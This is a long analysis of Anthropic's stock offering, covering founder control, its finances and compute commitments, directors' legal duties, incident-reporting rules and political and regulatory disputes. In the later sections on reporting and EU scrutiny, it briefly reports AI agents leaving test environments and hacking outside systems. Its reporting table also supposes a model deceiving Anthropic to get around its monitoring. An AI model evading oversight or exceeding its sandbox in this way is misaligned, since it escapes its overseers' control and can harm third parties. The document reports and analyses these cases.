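Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. At the offer price, that would be about $16 billion each, or roughly $112 billion for all seven. If they keep the pledge, it will be one of the largest acts of philanthropy in history.

Little suggests that anyone could force them to keep it. Lichtenberg reports it as a pledge and mentions no deadline, recipient or penalty. American courts sometimes enforce a promise to give, but usually because a particular charity had a contract or had relied on the money. With a general promise to give away most of one's wealth, nobody is in an obvious position to sue.

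Anthropic's own contribution is firmer, because the company has already put 846.8 million non-voting Class N shares, about 5% of its stock, into its Public Benefit Fund. Bilanz reports that the fund may donate to non-profit organisations or support the company's mission in other ways, which leaves Anthropic a good deal of freedom in how it uses the money.

The founders' pledge also has no effect on who controls the company. Lichtenberg reports that a co-founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the Class F share, which suggests that each must keep about 2%, or 4.8 million shares. A founder who gave away the promised 80% would still have ten times that many. If only three founders remained and each held the minimum, they would together own about 0.08% of the company's stock and control a majority of its general votes.

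Two charities that hold donated Anthropic stock have given Dario Amodei irrevocable proxies, which let him vote their shares.

The pledge probably makes the founders somewhat less tempted to take risks for money. But a founder who kept 20% would still have about $4 billion at the offer price, and few people would behave differently to get a fifth billion. A founder who cares about the charities also has a reason to want a high share price, since each extra dollar per share is worth about $190 million to them. This resembles Zarkesh's worry about influence, where generous and selfish motives both favour pushing ahead.

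The founders' legally binding promises to one another cover who votes the Class F share, not AI development. Commentators have not found one that commits the founders to stop training models under any circumstances.

### Founder control as protection and as a danger

Founder control has an advantage for anyone who wants Anthropic to be careful. When Amodei postponed the next model's pretraining at the end of November, less than two weeks after the shares began trading, no fund manager could call a vote to replace him. At an ordinary company, an investor who thought the delay wasteful could buy a large stake, nominate new directors and campaign for a faster schedule. The seven people who control Anthropic's general votes have been warning about AI for years, and at least some of them think it could kill everyone. Public shareholders would probably not take that risk more seriously than they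 do.

But the protection works only while the founders make good decisions. Shareholders can't remove them, and the trust can restrain them only until they persuade enough employees to overrule it. If Zarkesh is right that sincere people at Anthropic have gradually talked themselves into going faster, a structure that keeps those people in charge makes the mistake harder to correct. The founders may also change, or some of them may lose an argument with the others. Safety commentators who trust Amodei today would have to trust whichever two or three founders are left in twenty years, when the company may have far more powerful AI.

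The first argument is about pressure from investors, and the second is about errors by the founders. Investor pressure is well documented, since investors have pushed for growth at almost every technology company that went public. There is less evidence of Anthropic's founders resisting growth for the sake of safety. They approved the computing deals and the heavy use of Claude in research before any public shareholder could have demanded them. The trust is supposed to guard against the founders' errors, so safety commentators care much more about the terms of the override than about the 50.1%.

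### Who could delay a release

Suppose a few Anthropic researchers think the company's new model is too dangerous to release, and the chief executive disagrees.

Management first decides whether to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Under versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy from 2024 and 2025, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made such decisions, and the charter doesn't obviously take them away. When Stokel-Walker asked who has the final say, Frazier reported not having seen "any explicit mandate" that management defer to the board.

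The board could intervene anyway, because Delaware law gives directors ultimate authority over a company's business. Anthropic cites whether to deploy a particular AI system as an example of a decision in which its directors may weigh the public's interests against shareholders'. The trust's four directors could order a delay even if the other three objected, and could dismiss a chief executive who refused. With only three of the trust's directors in place, they would need to persuade one of the other directors, and under the rules loops described, the chief executive would break a tie.

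The trust could replace its directors if they declined to act, but that would probably take too long to stop a single release. The trustees would need to hear about the problem, agree on it, find new directors and wait for them to learn enough to vote. The advance notice that loops mentions covers the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, which may not include ordinary sales of access to one. The trust is better placed to change how the company behaves over several years than to stop an imminent release.

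The founders could stop the release from inside the company if enough of them objected, since they hold many of its senior jobs. Despite its 50.1%, the Class F share would be of limited help to them, because it elects only three directors. Public shareholders could not act in time to stop the release. Employees could refuse to do the work, or take their concerns to METR's embedded staff, who can publish a warning but not prevent a release.

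If the chief executive instead wants to delay a model that investors want released, only the board could overrule him, and neither the trust's directors nor the founders' directors would have much reason to. Anthropic's structure therefore makes it much easier for a cautious management to hold back a model than for anyone to restrain an incautious management.

OpenAI has a clearer rule on paper. Its Safety and Security Committee, which sits within the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. That power comes from an agreement with California's attorney general, so a public official has a reason to notice if the company ignores it. The foundation can also appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, though it owns only 26% of the equity.

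In practice the difference may be smaller. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, still decides first whether a model is safe enough to release. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, which reduces the conflict of interest.

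OpenAI's crisis in 2023 is a warning to both companies. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make the dismissal last against the staff and investors. The crisis didn't test a safety decision, because an independent review found that the board dismissed him over a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. Anthropic has taken votes away from its investors and given some to its staff, so a similar dispute there would depend even more on whether employees sided with the directors or the founders.

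## The accounts and the commitments to buy computing power

If Anthropic held back a model, it would still have to pay its bills, and the accounts in the S-1 are the best public evidence of whether it could. The figures for 2026 are unaudited, but Section 11 liability applies to them too, so Anthropic had good reason to get them right.

### Revenue, losses and cash

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, nearly five times its revenue. Revenue in the third quarter alone was about $17 billion.

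Most of that loss cost Anthropic no money. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes $72.4 billion of it to the rising value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that converts into a fixed number of shares, and the company's value then triples. The note is now worth about $3 billion, and the company records the extra $2 billion as a loss although it has paid nothing. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, according to Sacra's profile *Anthropic*. Mowshowitz considers the notes "already de facto converted", which would mean that Anthropic settles them in shares and other shareholders own a smaller part of the company.

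The operating loss, which leaves out these changes in value, was $693 million. Mowshowitz still calls Anthropic profitable, because its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash in the first half than they used. The difference is partly due to stock pay, which counts as an expense but uses no cash. Anthropic's own adjusted measure, which excludes stock pay and donated stock, shows an operating profit of $1.6 billion. Mowshowitz is right about cash, but Anthropic was profitable by the usual measure only in the second quarter, when it made $974 million.

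Anthropic went back to an operating loss in the third quarter, of $567 million. It blamed mainly the $5 billion of computing power it bought on expensive short-term contracts and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

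Hobart jokes that the second-quarter profit was a mistake, because the company had meant to grow faster. There is some truth in this, since Anthropic's largest cost is computing power that it buys in the expectation of growth. Whether it makes a small profit or a small loss depends mostly on how much it chose to buy.

Anthropic's cash is a better guide to whether it could wait. From its founding to the end of June, it raised $141 billion, and it still had about $131 billion at that point. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and could borrow another $14.8 billion under a credit agreement.

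### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Compute commitments are contracts that oblige Anthropic to pay for computing power in future years. The October filing left the total blank, so readers calculated it themselves. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026), published by Semafor, reported $417 billion, while Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion.

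Semafor's figure covers leases, under which Anthropic rents chips and facilities. Mowshowitz's larger figure evidently also includes contracts to buy computing as a service from cloud companies. Kahn (2026) put those service contracts at $475 billion or more in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

Adding Semafor's leases to Kahn's cloud contracts gives $892 billion, close to the $895.4 billion that Anthropic disclosed on November 2. The match may be partly luck. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, warns that the filing's categories overlap and can't simply be added. Some categories also stop at June 30, and Anthropic took on about $245 billion of further obligations after that date.

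The total had reached $900.9 billion by the November 10 amendment. Mowshowitz's estimate was about $100 billion too low, and he was probably right that Anthropic "will need more". The filing also mentions an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of Google's AI chips for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic left out of its table of commitments.

Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is about $68 billion a year. Mowshowitz's $800 billion equals nearly twelve years of revenue at that rate, and the November total equals more than thirteen. The comparison makes the debt look worse than it is, because revenue is still growing and the payments run until 2045. Sacra estimates that sales had reached an annual rate of $80 billion by the end of October.

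The payment schedule is more useful. The schedule in the table is calculated from the totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| Period | Payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

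In the first year, the payments would slightly exceed Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. They would be highest from late 2027 to the end of 2030, averaging about 1.7 times that revenue each year.

### Which payments Anthropic could avoid

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for computing capacity, whether or not it uses it. But Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, points out that Anthropic pays only as the capacity is delivered, so if a data centre is late, the payments for it are delayed too.

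Some of the power contracts are even less flexible. They run for 20 years, require payment regardless of use, and pass on fuel costs without a cap. Anthropic leases its Google chips from Broadcom for only five years, so it could still be paying for a gas plant long after replacing the chips the plant was built to power.

Other commitments, worth about $213.8 billion of the November 2 total, are less binding because they carry conditions or termination rights, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). For example, a supplier may first need to find financing or get a permit. Only $4.3 billion of this amount falls due by September 2027, so these terms could reduce payments at the later peak but would have almost no effect in the first year.

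Anthropic could end its two agreements with SpaceX sooner. They will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can end them on 90 days' notice once their initial periods expire in January and March 2027. Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic would drop these first. Anthropic would presumably need the capacity less if it had stopped training larger models, but SpaceX can also end the agreements while Anthropic still needs it.

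Anthropic also tries to secure buildings early and put off ordering chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". This gives it some room to buy fewer chips if it decides to slow down, but only those it hasn't ordered yet.

### The pressure to keep releasing models

Bills of this size could push Anthropic to release a model that its safety staff would rather hold back. Kahn quotes Anthropic's own statement that "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments.

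Anthropic's customers have made much weaker commitments to it than it has made to its suppliers, and many can use less or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, about a fifth of what it owes its suppliers over the following year. Its five largest customers brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, so losing one or two would noticeably reduce its revenue.

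Anthropic told investors in its draft S-1 that it keeps customers by releasing new models. Its prices are also falling. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts accompanying new models, together with contractual discounts, reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If Anthropic stopped improving its models, it would probably have to cut prices further to keep people using the old ones.

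The third quarter is also some evidence against this view. Growth slowed, but Anthropic's revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the unpopular Opus models did not drive away large numbers of customers. A long gap with no new model might be worse, and Anthropic hasn't tried one since it became this large.

Anthropic's own choices also increased its bills. It signed most of these contracts in 2026, well after it had begun warning about the dangers of moving too fast. Between the end of 2025 and June 30, 2026, its minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion, and its leases that had not yet started rose from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. If the payments now make it harder for Anthropic to slow down, it could have foreseen that.

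### How long the money would last

Anthropic (2026) announced when its offering closed on November 20 that the underwriting banks had used their full option to buy another 147 million shares. Including those shares, the company raised about $91.6 billion before fees. It also completed a private stock sale, which EconoTimes reports was planned at $26 billion. If that sale raised the planned amount, the new money and Anthropic's cash at the end of September total about $250 billion.

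A short delay would use up only part of this. Suppose holding back a model keeps revenue at $17 billion for one extra quarter, and growth then continues as before but three months late. Every later quarter brings in what the quarter before it would have brought. The total loss is therefore the difference between the quarterly revenue Anthropic would have reached and the $17 billion it started with:

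cost of a one-quarter delay = final quarterly revenue − starting quarterly revenue

If revenue would have reached $50 billion a quarter, the three-month delay costs $33 billion over the whole period, which is only about 13% of the cash. The calculation is least reliable if a rival uses the delay to take customers permanently.

In a harsher case, revenue stays at $68 billion a year. Anthropic's costs other than computing power, excluding stock pay and donated stock, were about $18 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. If those also stayed flat and the company signed no new contracts, it would fall short by about $21 billion in the first year and by $68 billion a year from then until the end of 2030. The shortfalls would total about $241 billion, so the $250 billion would just about cover them. From 2031 the bills would drop and Anthropic would have a surplus of about $20 billion a year.

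If revenue instead fell by half at once, the money would run out in late summer 2029. Both cases assume that Anthropic pays every commitment in full and borrows nothing. They also ignore interest, tax and bank fees, so the dates are rough.

The commitments therefore don't force Anthropic to release its next model on time. It could delay one model by three or six months and remain very far from insolvency. It has postponed the next pretraining run, which suggests that management agrees.

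Stopping for years would be harder. Customers would have time to leave, and no board would willingly lose $250 billion while it waited for better alignment research. Suppliers' lenders might also become worried, since developers borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay. That could release Anthropic from some conditional contracts, but it would make new ones harder to get when the company wanted to start again. If Lifland is right that the necessary slowdown would take many years, Anthropic probably couldn't pay for it alone without renegotiating its commitments.

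Amodei said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that Anthropic planned for this sort of disappointment by buying computing power for a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning one it expected to beat about nine times out of ten. If Anthropic still follows that rule, it could grow much more slowly than it expects, for whatever reason, and still meet its obligations. But it made almost all of the commitments after he said this, and it may have abandoned the rule in 2026.

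For delays of a few months, competitive pressure is probably stronger than pressure from creditors. Anthropic would lose ground to OpenAI and Google, and its share price might fall, long before it missed a payment. Its executives may find those losses very hard to accept, but the losses would not mean that Anthropic was unable to afford the delay.

### What the accounts leave out

The most useful missing figure is how quickly revenue falls when a new model is late. Anthropic could estimate this from its records of how much customers spend on each model as it ages and how many leave when a competitor releases a better one. A delay would cost little revenue if most customers stay for a year, but if half of them leave within a quarter, the halved-revenue case above becomes a reasonable forecast.

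Investors would also need to know how Anthropic divides its computing power between serving customers and building new models, because a company that paused training could use the freed capacity to serve customers. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half. Global Data Center Hub gives $8.9 billion for all computing and infrastructure, which would leave up to $6.5 billion for research and other uses. Kahn also reports $9.7 billion of computing costs for research alone, but this is more than Global Data Center Hub's total, so it probably includes salaries or other research spending. If research and other uses accounted for $6.5 billion, Anthropic could still redirect most of its computing power to customers, provided enough of them wanted it.

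The published totals combine firm and conditional contracts over more than three years. A year-by-year payment schedule that identified the computing power Anthropic could cancel or resell would show how bad 2027 to 2030 is.

Spending on safety research is missing too, and Sacra's detailed figures from the November 2 amendment have no line for it. Anthropic reported that safety research used 6% of its research computing in one week in July. If that share was typical, and research used the whole $6.5 billion, safety research used about $390 million of computing power in the first half, or 2.4% of revenue. This estimate excludes salaries, which may be the larger cost. The third-quarter charge for matching employees' donations was about five times the $390 million, though some of those donations may pay for safety research elsewhere.

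A figure for safety spending would show whether Anthropic could afford much more safety research without delaying a model. On the estimate above, doubling the computing power for safety would have cost $390 million in a half-year when operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash. The harder problem might be taking chips away from other research, since Anthropic says it never has enough of them. The figure would not show whether the company could afford to delay a model, because most of the cost of a delay is lost revenue.

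The accounts include one estimate of how much revenue Anthropic might lose by enforcing its rules. Customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The estimate combines dangerous uses with ordinary breaches of contract, so stopping only the dangerous uses would put less revenue at risk, possibly much less.

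## Duties to shareholders, the law and the government

When Anthropic turns away a customer who breaks its rules, its shareholders lose money. Directors of an ordinary company would defend that choice by arguing that it protects long-run profits, but Anthropic's directors don't need that argument because Delaware law requires them to weigh other people's interests too.

### The duty to balance

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires the board of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. If Anthropic's staff are right about what AI might do, the people materially affected include nearly everyone.

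The law doesn't assign weights to the three. A director meets the duty by making a decision that is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock is not by itself a conflict. If the safety staff asked the board to hold back a model for three months at a cost of $33 billion, directors who studied the evidence and agreed to the delay would have met their duty. Directors who studied the same evidence and released the model would probably have met it too, unless the danger was so obvious that no sensible person would have gone ahead. Shareholders worried about safety have almost as little legal recourse against a careless board as shareholders who want more profit have against a careful one.

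The duty makes the most difference when someone offers to buy the company. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. Elon Musk offered so much more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run it. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken his suitability into account. But the founders' voting control already makes an unwelcome takeover of Anthropic very unlikely, so this protection adds little.

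Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) similarly wants investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Legally, the directors would keep that authority but would have no obligation to use it.

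Few other public benefit corporations are listed, so there is little precedent. They include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems. All are much smaller than Anthropic, and none sells a product that its own staff think might cause human extinction.

### Who can sue

Section 365 also says that directors owe no duty to the people their company affects. Someone hurt by a weapon that Claude helped to design might be able to sue Anthropic for negligence, but could not sue the directors for failing to balance competing interests properly. Only shareholders can bring that suit, and Section 367 requires them to own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

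At the offer price, 2% of Anthropic was worth about $30 billion. The listing replaced that with a far lower threshold:

shares needed = $2,000,000 ÷ $83 ≈ 24,100

About 20,600 shares would have been enough to qualify at the first day's closing price of $97.17. A thousand people with 25 shares each could qualify together, and so could a campaign group with one rich donor.

Winning a suit would be much harder than qualifying to bring one. Shareholders who sue on a company's behalf must usually have owned stock when the board made the decision, and must either ask the board to act first or show that asking would be pointless. They would then need to prove that the decision was uninformed, conflicted or indefensible. Delaware also lets companies shield directors who had no conflict of interest from paying damages for balancing interests badly, so a successful suit would most likely lead to a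 court order.

The same threshold applies to shareholders who think the board cares too much about safety. They are more likely to have $2 million of stock already, and they can afford better lawyers.

A shareholder who mainly wants information can instead use Section 220 of the same law, which lets holders of any size inspect certain board records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing of which they have some evidence. Safety commentators would probably learn more from the minutes of a meeting about a dangerous model than from a failed lawsuit over it.

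### The benefit report

Section 366 requires the company to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The board must state its objectives, the standards it chose for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and its assessment of how well the company did.

The board therefore sets the standards and judges its own performance against them. Delaware law doesn't require the board to publish its report or use an outside auditor unless the company's charter or bylaws do. A report sent to the shareholders of a company this size would probably not stay private, though. Kreps worries that people inside the "Silicon Valley bubble" are so convinced they are doing good that they might not ask the right questions about how to measure it.

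The board could adopt demanding standards for its report, such as the share of computing power that goes to safety research, the time between a model's misbehaviour and its discovery, and the number of releases delayed. These figures would fill some of the gaps in the accounts, and readers could compare them from one report to the next. The board would also comply with the law if it measured scientific discoveries and charitable donations instead.

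### What the listing adds

As a listed company, Anthropic has to file annual and quarterly reports with the SEC that include its accounts, risk factors and significant legal proceedings. The S-1 already covered the third quarter, so the first regular report should be the annual one for 2026, due by the end of March 2027. The company also has to file a "current report" within four business days for certain events, including major contracts, changes of directors and material cybersecurity incidents.

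Anthropic also becomes open to fraud suits over anything it tells the market, including in interviews. These are harder to win than suits over the S-1, because investors have to show that the company misled them deliberately or recklessly.

Anthropic also describes itself on the cover of the S-1 as a "controlled company", Nasdaq's term for one in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Nasdaq doesn't require such companies to have a majority of independent directors, or to leave executive pay and board nominations to independent directors, but it does require an independent audit committee.

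The exemption for nominations matters a great deal at Anthropic because of how the seventh director is chosen. According to Ortutay, the trust directly elects three of the seven directors and nominates the seventh, who may cast the deciding vote. But it can't appoint or remove the seventh without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. At most listed companies, the founders couldn't control nominations because independent directors would oversee them.

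The trust's majority is weaker than it first appears, because the trust can fill three seats alone but needs the founders' agreement for the fourth. Any majority it assembled against the founders would therefore include someone they could have refused. Gadinis makes the same point about dismissals, writing that if the trustees disagree with the directors, "they may not be able to remove a majority".

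### Whether safety incidents must be reported

No item on the SEC's list of reportable events specifically covers AI safety. The cybersecurity item comes closest, but it concerns threats to the reporting company's own systems and data. If Claude breaks into another company's server, that company may have to file a report, but Anthropic might not have to.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But the law defines critical incidents narrowly.

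| Event | Current report to the SEC | Incident report under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights | Yes, if material to investors | Only if death or injury results |
| Claude enters an outside company's system during a test | Not under the cybersecurity item | Probably not, if nobody is hurt and Claude did not deceive Anthropic |
| In ordinary use, a model deceives Anthropic to get around its monitoring | No specific item | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
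| A model sends the police a false tip that ends up as spam | No | No |

Anthropic would also have to mention an incident in its next quarterly or annual report if leaving it out made the rest of the report misleading. For a company worth more than a trillion dollars, few incidents short of a disaster would be costly enough to meet that test. A less costly incident might still meet it if it showed that customers or regulators were likely to lose confidence in Claude.

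Securities law has already led to one important safety disclosure, the November 10 amendment in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had to keep its prospectus accurate because it was selling shares at the time. If it had reached the same conclusion in January, nothing on the SEC's list of events that companies must report promptly would clearly have applied, and investors might not have learned of it until the end of March.

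### Whether executives will speak less freely

Lawyers generally advise executives of listed companies to say less, which would be a real loss if it applied to warnings about AI. But securities law gives executives more reason to avoid reassurance than warnings. Shareholders usually sue after the share price falls, claiming that the company made things sound better than they were. They can quote an executive who said "our models are safe", but a warning that AI could kill everyone weakens their case. Congress's 1995 protection for forecasts didn't apply to the offering, but it covers Anthropic now that the company is listed, provided its forecasts come with meaningful warnings.

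The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie* (2024) that pure silence does not count as a misleading statement under the main securities anti-fraud rule, though a half-truth can. An executive who starts to describe a danger therefore has to describe it fairly, so saying nothing or changing the subject is legally safer. Amodei's evasive answer to Anderson Cooper in September fits that incentive.

His essay of November 30 discussed the dangers of AI and a delay to the next model. He published it twelve days after Anthropic priced its shares, though newly listed companies customarily keep quiet for about 25 days. But shareholders can't dismiss him, so he can ignore cautious lawyers more easily than a manager three levels below him can.

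Other rules encourage openness. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and protects employees who report serious dangers. The listing adds federal protection for employees who report suspected securities fraud. Gadinis expects to "get a lot more information" from Anthropic as a public company, because many more people will ask it questions and it will want investors to trust it. He is probably right that there will be more, but stock analysts mostly ask about growth and margins, so safety commentators may have to keep asking their own questions.

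### The warning about political backlash

Anthropic tells investors that its positions on AI safety could harm it politically. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes its warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Lansing reproduces the next passage of the filing, in which Anthropic says that it has taken part in politics through advocacy and contributions and will probably continue to do so.

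Anthropic doesn't name the president, but Axios thought the subtext was clear. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Axios's summary that the company may remain a target of the Trump administration and doesn't plan to change its behaviour. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, thinks the company is right to worry about its regulatory future. Lansing concludes that Anthropic weighed the risk of its political activity and decided it was worth taking. Mowshowitz titled one part of his notes "We're Too Safety".

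Anthropic faced hostility from the White House before it filed its S-1. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means getting rules written to suit one's own company. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

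Investors can take this warning more literally than the one about extinction, because much of what it describes had happened before they read it.

### The Pentagon and the export controls

The dispute with the Department of War began when Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The department then labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a term meant for suppliers whose products might endanger national security.

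Anthropic sued the government, and in August a federal district court largely agreed that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warns investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

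According to Fortune (2026), the Department of War said that by mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth boasted that he had thrown the company out of the building "forever". Few other customers seem to have been put off, since Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in each of the first two quarters of 2026.

The refusal is some of the better evidence that Anthropic will give up business on principle, because the company held out after the government had made the consequences clear. It is less useful as evidence about catastrophic risk. Safety commentators mostly want to know whether Anthropic would hold back a model that might not work as intended, and in this case it was objecting to what people would do with a model that did.

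In June, about two weeks after Anthropic confidentially submitted its draft S-1, the government imposed export controls on the company's newest models. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over a weekend to argue against the decision. Fable 5 came off the market, though evidently only for a time, since Mowshowitz lists complaints about Fable among the reasons for slower growth in the third quarter.

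Some critics of Anthropic's approach to regulation also disliked the intervention. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and R Street's own Adam Thierer, who called the action "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem" and predicted that companies would "slow-walk new models" for fear of arbitrary, unexplained controls. Some safety commentators would welcome slower releases, but a company that fears an unpredictable government has as much reason to delay a safe model as a dangerous one, and more reason to please officials than to test carefully.

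### The leaked federal bill

Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to remove a dangerous model immediately, and wants Congress to define the procedure. He thinks the Fable takedown was a terrible way to do it and permanently damaged relations with American allies. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, would let the Commerce Department, relying on an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards.

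Critics objected that the bill would override too much state law, make it too hard to block a model, and set the threshold for harm too high. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded in a post. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through that post line by line in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Cimino said Congress should override state law only in exchange for "a very strong federal standard". He said the draft left child protection, whistleblower laws and common-law liability to the states, and promised to make it clearer that they could also set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz welcomed the change but didn't think the draft came close to a very strong standard.

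Cimino and Mowshowitz disagree most about how the government should block a model. Cimino wanted courts to act quickly, as they can over urgent workplace or chemical hazards, but to apply a standard high enough to prevent abuse. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He added that under workplace safety law the government can get a temporary order before the other side is heard. He wanted the government to take the model down first and argue afterwards, and thought Anthropic's version looked like the company putting its business interests first.

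Mowshowitz has the better argument about speed. A developer whose model is wrongly blocked loses some weeks of sales, and a court can later lift the block, but a model that helps someone start an epidemic can't be recalled. Cimino's worry about abuse is still hard to dismiss, because a federal court had just found that the government retaliated against the company raising it. A short automatic block followed by a hearing within days would partly address both concerns.

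The threshold of more than 50 deaths startled Lansing, but Cimino said Anthropic had taken it from existing California law. The state's SB 53 does define catastrophic risk by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Mowshowitz regards such numbers as a compromise that made sense when the industry had more political power. He thinks recent incidents have strengthened the case for a lower threshold, and Cimino agreed that it was probably time to look at it again.

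The draft also left out industry-wide standards for using AI to accelerate AI development, which Anthropic tells investors it advocates. In a passage of the S-1 that Lansing quotes, the company says these standards are meant to keep capabilities from advancing faster than safety, and warns that they could affect when it releases models. Cimino said the ideas in Amodei's essay on pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become legislation. Mowshowitz was unimpressed by this explanation, because congressional offices treat a draft bill as what a company is asking for.

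### State officials and the European Commission

The federal government had mostly punished Anthropic for restricting its models, but some state and city officials thought it was restricting them too little. In October Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, urged the company to pause the offering until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. On the day Anthropic priced its shares, officials from five Democratic-led states pressed it to explain how it could warn of catastrophe and still go public, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney.

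The letter couldn't stop the offering, which went ahead that evening. But its authors' party had just won both houses of Congress, along with the governorships of Texas, Georgia, New Mexico and Nevada, all important states for data centres. Levine also helps oversee pension funds that invest hundreds of billions of dollars. If these funds buy Anthropic's stock, as most large funds eventually will through an index, they will easily pass the $2 million threshold for a balancing suit.

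European regulators have stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, a 3% fine would be about $2 billion. The company could easily pay that, but losing access to the European market would do it much more harm.

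The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked outside systems. On December 4, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could begin that month.

Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the servers that Claude entered were real. But Anthropic had meant to run a simulation, and the phrase seems written for companies that deliberately test products on the public. If the Commission decides that the exemption applies, a developer would face stricter European rules for a planned trial than for an accident during a private test.

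## What current and former staff say about the culture

A company's employees see problems first and are sometimes the only people who do, while regulators mostly see what the company reports to them. Anthropic warns investors that it could lose key staff. Mowshowitz's notes on the filing include the heading "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People", which apparently echoes "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan OpenAI employees posted in 2023 while demanding Altman's return.

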